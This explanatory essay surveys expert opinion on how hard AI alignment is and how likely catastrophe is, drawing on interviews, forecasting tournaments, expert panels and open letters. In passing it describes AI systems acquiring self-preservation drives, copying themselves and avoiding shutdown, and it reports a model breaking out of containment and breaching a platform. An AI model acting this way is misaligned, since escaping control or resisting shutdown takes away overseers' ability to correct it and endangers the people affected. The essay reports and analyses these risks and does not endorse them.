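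Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the "AI as controllable tool" view, future systems will resemble other software, people can switch them off, and the warnings are exaggerated. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives of their own and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who leaned toward the tool view wanted AGI sooner. The statement that people can switch AI systems off received an average rating of 3.4 from those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 from those who never wanted it.

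The clusters are groups of beliefs that tend to go together, not two groups of people. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents probably held a mixture of beliefs from both clusters. The distinction still identifies a real crux, which is whether an AI system has goals of its own. If it doesn't, a badly specified task is a bug that people can fix once they notice it, but a system that has goals and can plan has a reason to keep people from noticing.

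### Researchers at AI companies and at universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a different dividing line in a later study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. If such systems kept building better successors, people might have much less time to solve alignment, so the subject is closely related to the lateness claim.

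They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of the 25 came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight from related conference workshops, and ten from personal contacts and recommendations by other participants. Eleven worked or had worked at one of the leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would speed up every other danger. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. The figure of 20 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because the team deliberately looked for people who had worked on or thought about the subject. In 16 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth for technical reasons such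 as a shortage of computing power or data, so at least 11 of the 20 must have had such doubts and still ranked the risk among the worst.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognize such ideas in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

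The participants offered several explanations for the divide:

- **Experience:** company staff had watched their own systems improve and had seen earlier predictions of a limit fail.
- **Culture:** company leaders encouraged talk about these scenarios, while an academic who raised them risked "being a bit of a crackpot" in colleagues' eyes.
- **Selection:** people who already believed in rapid progress left universities for the companies.
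- **Money:** companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

The academic caution has some history behind it. A report on the future of the field by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, includes a chapter on ethics and safety led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell. The chapter describes how the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and how its members learned to avoid speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took up that speculation instead. An academic's silence about advanced AI may therefore reflect professional norms as much as a considered judgment that the risk is low.

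If company staff are more worried because of what they have seen, outsiders should give their opinion extra weight, but not if selection or money explains the gap. Twenty-five interviews cannot show which explanation is right. Severin Field alone developed the themes, and Claude sorted participants into the categories used in the charts. The paper also gives two different figures for how many participants expected companies to keep their most capable research systems to themselves. One is 17 of 25, and the other is half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus.

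The divide may also involve a smaller group than industry as a whole. In Gates's interviews, academics were slightly more likely than people in industry to accept both arguments, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey the two groups had the same median estimate of the probability of extinction. Among Field's 111 respondents, people in industry agreed a little more than academics that the risks are overstated. Most people in industry don't work at a leading AI company. The 25 interviews were also mainly about how fast AI will advance, rather than how hard it will be to align.

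### Doubt that current methods would lead to general intelligence

For the same report, AAAI surveyed AI researchers sometime between summer 2024 and early 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. O'Donovan and colleagues write that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Only 36% answered the questions in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Of those who did, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. According to the chapter, people who care about hype may have been more likely to pick that topic.

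Doubt about scaling can make a researcher unconcerned even if they have no opinion on alignment. AAAI's figure does not show how many respondents reasoned this way, but the other studies suggest that some researchers do. Gates's interviewees often gave slow progress as their reason for dismissing advanced AI. Among Field's respondents, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it.

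Researchers can also doubt scaling and still be seriously concerned about AI risk. Russell, whose argument the AI Impacts surveys used, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling seemed misplaced, according to TechSpot. In AAAI's survey, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

AI progress since 2024 has undermined one reason for ignoring alignment, the belief that machines would not do serious research for many decades. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems have since proved theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Field defined AGI by the ability to do research better than the best scientists, and in mathematics that no longer looks remote.

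A respondent could fairly reply that AAAI asked about scaling up current approaches, while developers have also changed how they train models, for example by rewarding them for correct reasoning. Success in mathematics doesn't prove general intelligence either. But the alignment problem is much the same whether advanced AI comes from larger models or better training.

Researchers who drop this objection will not necessarily become pessimists. They may decide that testing and oversight will be enough, as many of Gates's interviewees did. The answers from 2022 to 2025 can't show which reasons people have replaced it with.

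### Whether unworried researchers have simply not read the arguments

Many people who worry about alignment believe their colleagues would worry too if they knew the arguments. Field offers some support for this, suggesting that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The survey asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency Russell described for AI systems to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their task. In the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little about it. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which understates how many had.

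Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of other respondents. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation.

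Safety researchers account for part of even this weak relationship, because they know the vocabulary from their work. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and four of them (15%) agreed with the off-switch statement. The averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of seven, none of whom can have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, the share among the other familiar respondents was four in 19, or 21%. That is still well below 41%, but it is based on very few answers.

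Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. Half of Field's respondents thought that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, although most of them hardly knew the phrase "instrumental convergence". Gates's interviews separate the two better, because everyone heard the arguments explained. Roughly 57 of the 97 interviewees had never heard of AI alignment, and 30 of those, a little over half, accepted the alignment argument at some point. Among those who had heard of it, a little under two-thirds did. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

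About 40 people heard the alignment argument in an hour's conversation, could question someone who knew it well, and never accepted it. Some might have changed their minds after reading more, but they did have replies to the argument. Thomas Dietterich is an even clearer case of informed disagreement. Scientific American reported that he refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey, and he sat on AAAI's panel with Russell, so he almost certainly knows the argument.

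#### Familiarity as a result of concern

As with the conference authors who had thought more about AI risk, concern could also lead to familiarity. A researcher who finds a two-minute summary alarming will probably read more and pick up the vocabulary, while one who finds it implausible won't look further. Selection into safety work strengthens the pattern, since worried researchers are more likely to choose it.

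Unfamiliarity is a tempting explanation because it lets people on either side discount an opponent's opinion without answering it. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could use the same kind of evidence to conclude that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. Blaming researchers' disagreement on unfamiliarity would be a similar mistake, even though researchers are not the general public.

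#### What a before-and-after test can settle

If ignorance explains the lack of worry, giving people the arguments should make them more worried. Field tried this. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short text and rated the statements again. Chance decided which of four texts they saw:

- an extract from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mainly about other technologies
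- an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

Readers liked Russell's text best. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is slight evidence against the idea that unworried researchers only need to see the arguments to become concerned. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so only a large shift would have been distinguishable from chance. They also spent only a few minutes reading an extract from a large literature.

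Gates's conversations seem to have had more effect. Gates contacted 86 of the interviewees again five to six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new in their work because of it. But the question did not cover which way their beliefs had moved. About 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the others may have become more worried, and some may have found better reasons not to worry. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have said the same after an hour's conversation about something else.

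A better experiment would combine the two designs. A team would randomly assign several hundred researchers to read either the case for worry or an equally long text on another subject, and would ask them the same questions before, just after and six months later. Because of the random assignment, earlier concern could not explain a difference between the groups. This would show whether the case for worry changes the opinions of researchers like these, by how much and for how long.

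Such an experiment would not show how today's worried researchers came to be worried, since a text can persuade participants even if most specialists formed their opinion in some other way. People who answer the same questions twice may also guess the purpose and give the answer they think the team wants, or repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent. A shift toward worry would not prove that the worry is justified, because a one-sided case can persuade people even when it is wrong.

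The team could address part of that last problem by giving another group of participants the best case against worry, and a further group both cases. If each case on its own changed its readers' views by about the same amount, the experiment would mostly have measured persuasion. If people who studied both cases disagreed less afterward, missing information probably caused some of the disagreement. If they disagreed as much as before, the cause would more likely be different expectations about the future, a possibility that structured debates between forecasters can examine in more depth.

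## Forecasters, economists and other professions

In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, had people with opposing views on AI risk debate for weeks or months. Very few of them changed their minds. Many participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, so the studies also show how such forecasters judge the danger.

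### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on a public forecasting website, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters' track record is mostly on geopolitical questions.

From June through October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They worked in four stages, discussing their forecasts in teams and revising them.

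Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward for accuracy because nobody will know the right answers for decades. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommended a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what other forecasters will answer and score better the closer they get. The organizers used this method and paid bonuses to people who also wrote persuasive explanations.

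They asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
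| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 were nearly six times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. Forecasters with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, but this may not favor the superforecasters. They scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

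Neither question was about alignment. The teams argued mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Skeptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. This argument supports optimism about P(catastrophe, given failure) rather than about alignment itself.

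In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about two dozen AI experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. With this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times as high as the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times as high with it, so different expectations about the arrival of advanced AI explain only a small part of the gap. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause.

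The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI. But when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups still gave AI the largest share.

#### Who the experts were and why few people moved

The experts were not representative of their fields. According to figures from the full report, cited in comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19%). One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months on such a project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The difference between the two groups therefore reflects their social circles and temperaments as well as their knowledge of AI.

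Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding also has an explanation that doesn't involve this bias, since someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that do not exist yet has no reason to make extreme forecasts for the next two years.

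The format may have made persuasion harder too. Participants in the online discussion recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for feedback. One wanted to set up calls so that people could properly examine each other's assumptions.

### Eight weeks of structured discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute's second study, in April and May 2023, covered only AI and included video calls. According to its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the team recruited 11 "skeptical" participants, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

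| Median answer | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

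The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, but the discussion was not the only cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Nor does disagreement about whether very capable AI will exist this century, since both groups considered it very likely. The institute identifies four differences that mattered more:

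- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Only the question about goals is directly about alignment, although society's response affects how much time and money alignment research gets. The skeptics' 0.12% therefore does not mean they saw a 99.88% chance that alignment will succeed. The figure also depends on a narrow definition of "existential catastrophe", which covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for a million years. If AI systems took all power from humanity but left billions of people alive in a working economy, that loss of control would not count. One commenter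 who otherwise shared the concerned group's probabilities thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

The two groups nearly agreed on the likelihood of severe outcomes over a thousand years. That question used a longer list of outcomes, which included misaligned AI halving the population and very low human well-being. Several skeptics considered themselves worried about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The groups also had different habits of thought. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

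#### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates as much as possible. Suppose a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise her estimate to 29.7%, then the average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is still 25%:

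0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of her possible estimates after learning the answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, has to equal her current 25%. If she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. The question is still informative because she will end up at one of two clearly different numbers. At least half the participants in each group had a question about as informative.

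Very few questions were useful to both sides. The best was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organization, would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Progress in alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the skeptics' views much.

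The skeptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. This incident is closer to what the skeptics had asked to see than anything available in 2023, but a single breach falls well short of demonstrating a system that can copy itself and resist shutdown.

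The study explains how some well-informed people disagree, but not how common their views are. The team chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so nobody in the middle took part.

### How their forecasts of AI progress have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

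| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' better results on AI may partly come from a general tendency of specialists to expect their own field to advance quickly. Their accuracy about AI progress therefore doesn't necessarily mean they are right about the danger. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

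Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk, so this accuracy gives no reason to trust either low or high estimates more.

Superforecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, which both groups considered 80% likely, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. AGI here meant AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at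 no more than five times the cost.

AI had nearly reached one of the panel's short-range forecasts before the survey closed. Panelists forecast the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

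None of these forecasts is a judgment about alignment, and earlier dates were not associated with general pessimism about AI. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### What the expert panel thinks about catastrophe

At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports almost no differences by profession in the first three surveys. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The institute had to correct its account of one survey question after criticism from titotal, in *Explaining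 a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and from others. The results undermine the idea that economists expect much less from AI than technologists do, but the questions were about AI progress and its effects, so they don't show whether the professions agree about alignment.

The panel turned to catastrophe in May and June 2026. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists gave the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They answered for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks:

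| Median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the rapid-progress figure of 10% is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, although AI has since advanced faster than they expected. The most likely reason is that the panel includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament drew heavily on the effective altruism community. Opinion may also have changed, but that can't be determined by comparing two different samples.

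Superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about some kinds of harm. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the median expert said 62% and the median member of the public said 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. An AI system can cause an infrastructure failure without having a hidden goal, so a respondent could think such an event is very likely and still think alignment is easy.

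The panel gave higher estimates under rapid progress because governments and society would have less time to adapt, which is similar to the reasoning behind the lateness claim. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, which is also why Garriga-Alonso and others are hopeful about alignment. The panel also expected large benefits from rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases.

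### Economists and risk professionals

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and coauthors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and three universities surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers asked how AI would affect the economy and why respondents thought so.

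Growth forecasts are a poor substitute for opinions on alignment. An economist may predict modest growth because she expects weak AI, or because she expects powerful AI that companies adopt slowly. An economist who predicts a boom must expect AI to do useful work for a while, but he could believe either that alignment is easy or that AI systems will behave well until they are strong enough to take control.

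In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked more directly about harm in a three-round Delphi study of AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, according to MIT Sloan. The 272 participants judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. According to Axios, they saw a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions.

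The main difference between this result and the forecasting panel's is the definition of catastrophe. The panel's experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 1%, even with rapid progress, but for them a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the MIT study, it could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it caused more than $100 billion in losses.

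The MIT participants also estimated the chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the chance was still above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for several, including dangerous capabilities, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment. One participant wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale up AI systems, which makes them hard to predict and control. That is close to the pessimistic view, but the high score for inequality shows that much of the concern in this study is not about misaligned AI.

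Risk managers at insurance and financial companies also worry about AI. In January 2026, 350 of them ranked 17 risks and put harmful outcomes from AI first, ahead of financial volatility (Li, 2026, *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey*). A ranking contains no probabilities, and ordinary AI errors can badly hurt an insurer, so the survey is evidence only that AI risk has become a mainstream business concern.

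### Knowledge of AI and a record of accurate forecasts

AI experts assigned higher probabilities to AI progress than superforecasters did, so subject knowledge seems to help with questions about AI capabilities. But an extinction forecast also depends on war, biology, and how governments react under pressure, and training in machine learning helps little with those. Superforecasters are used to weighing such things, but their record comes from questions that resolved within about two years, mostly in geopolitics, where a forecaster can look up how often similar events happened in the past.

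There is no such history for extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that none of the comparisons people have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, gives any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That may be too strong, since accidents do show how organizations handle dangerous technology. But there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate how often it goes wrong.

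The tournament's results suggest why success on ordinary questions may not carry over. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that then did not occur. That rule will look accurate until something unprecedented happens. Specialized AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that for these systems, as for humans, researchers still need to find out how accuracy declines on less traditional questions.

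Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. The final estimates from the structured discussion, 0.12% and 20%, differ by a factor of 167. If an observer considers them equally credible now, more than seventy years without a catastrophe, up to 2100, should raise the observer's confidence that the skeptics had the better estimate only from 50% to 56%. The skeptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned forecasters gave it 80%, and 99.88 divided by their sum, 179.88, is about 56%.

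CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes expressing such opinions as a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If a six-sided die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, and at most four in six if all three unseen sides have stars. A single figure would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from the unseen sides. Similarly, a forecaster might say that the risk from AI is at least 0.1% and at most 30%. Unlike an answer of "5%", that range would show readers that she doesn't know how hard alignment will be.

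## Open letters, public warnings and expert reports

Surveys rarely single out staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so much of the public evidence about their opinions comes from statements they have signed and warnings they have posted under their own names. Signing is public, so signers probably mean it. But someone else usually wrote the statement, and there is no record of the people who decided not to sign.

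### What the signers agreed to

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center said it aimed to open up discussion and show that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

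The word "risk" sets no minimum probability, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign the statement as honestly as one who puts it at 60%. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed it and describes the odds as "not zero", according to Fortune (2026). The statement also covers extinction by any route, so someone who worries only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could sign it and still think alignment is easy.

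The second statement makes a much stronger demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supported the work and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and several religious leaders.

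Signing a stronger demand doesn't necessarily mean believing that alignment is harder. People can support a ban on untested drugs without believing that most new drugs are poisonous. A signer might expect researchers to solve alignment within a few years and want them to finish first, or might care mainly about public consent. The statement also makes measuring expert opinion a practical problem, because someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree before the ban could end.

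The most recent of the three, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), comes from company staff. Its 1,171 signers include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

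Of the three statements, this one comes closest to the claim that a solution to alignment will arrive too late. But the signers say only that society "may need the option to buy time". Someone who sees a 10% chance of running out of time could agree with every word. Set against the four claims about difficulty, the statements commit their signers to rather little:

| Statement | Importance | Relative difficulty | Lateness | Catastrophe |
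|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, extinction risk | Probably, though the worry could be misuse | No | No | As a risk, not as the likely result |
| 2025, superintelligence | Implied by the demand for proof of safety | No | No | No |
| 2026, pacing | Yes | No | As a real risk, not as a forecast | No |

Many signers hold views that go beyond the statement they signed. On the *Pacing the Frontier* website, 76 of them added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wants the world to slow it down. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Christian Ryan of Anthropic cites geopolitics, the liberties of the free world and prosperity for everyone. These three people hold different views, but each counts as one signature. The comments also don't show what the other signers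 think, because only 6% of signers wrote one and they were probably the keenest.

### The missing denominator

Whether 1,171 people are a large part of the industry depends on how many could have signed, and the statement lists only those who did. Google and Meta are huge companies, and most of their employees don't build frontier AI. The signers also include a chief strategy officer and staff of smaller firms, so the right total is not simply the number of researchers at the biggest developers. The totals below are hypothetical, but they show how much the choice matters:

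| People who could have signed | Share who signed | Share of non-signers who must agree for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 59% | None |
| 5,000 | 23% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 43% |
| 20,000 | 6% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 49% |

The signers alone would be a majority only if fewer than 2,342 people could have signed, and a 75% consensus only if no more than 1,561 could have. If more people could have signed, the result depends on what the non-signers think.

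A petition counts the people who signed it but doesn't measure how many of the others agree. If 1,200 people sign out of 10,000 who could have, support is 12% when none of the others agree and 56% when half of them do.

The 2023 statement shows how badly a count of signatures can understate agreement. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that it had more than 350 signers at launch. Even if all of them had been conference authors, they would have made up only about 2% of the 18,459 authors whom AI Impacts contacted that October. Yet 70% of those who answered the survey's question about safety research wanted society to give it a higher priority. Even if every author who ignored the survey disagreed, supporters would still be about a tenth of everyone contacted, or five times the share that could have signed. The statement and the survey question differ,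 but most people who roughly agreed with the statement clearly did not sign it.

People have various reasons not to sign. Some never hear about a statement in time. The pacing statement had 1,134 names at launch and later reached 1,171, so nearly all the signatures came before most of the public knew about it. Some employees avoid petitions, fear trouble with their managers or don't want to appeal to the US government. Others may have found the statement too weak because they want a pause now. Some think the danger is exaggerated. Nobody can say how large each group is without asking the people who didn't sign.

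Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Their staff could therefore sign at little risk to their careers, and a few may have felt that they ought to. A signature from an employee of a company that opposed the statement would be better evidence of strong conviction.

### Warnings in September and October 2026

An individual can make more precise claims than a large group of signers can agree on. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. His public warning prompted others to state their own views.

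| Person | Claim | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, former Anthropic researcher | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | None |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano, new member of OpenAI's board | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term | None, but a "meaningful risk" |
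| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |

In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. This is a claim about the opinions of thousands of colleagues, most of whom he cannot have asked. Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported his account, but with Coxon they are four people from one company, and three of them work on safety. "Could" is also a weak word, since anyone who gives extinction a 1% chance believes it could happen.

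Coxon's complaint was mainly about the companies. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. That pressure keeps researchers working on systems they consider dangerous, because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. A person could accept all of this and still think alignment would be manageable with more time.

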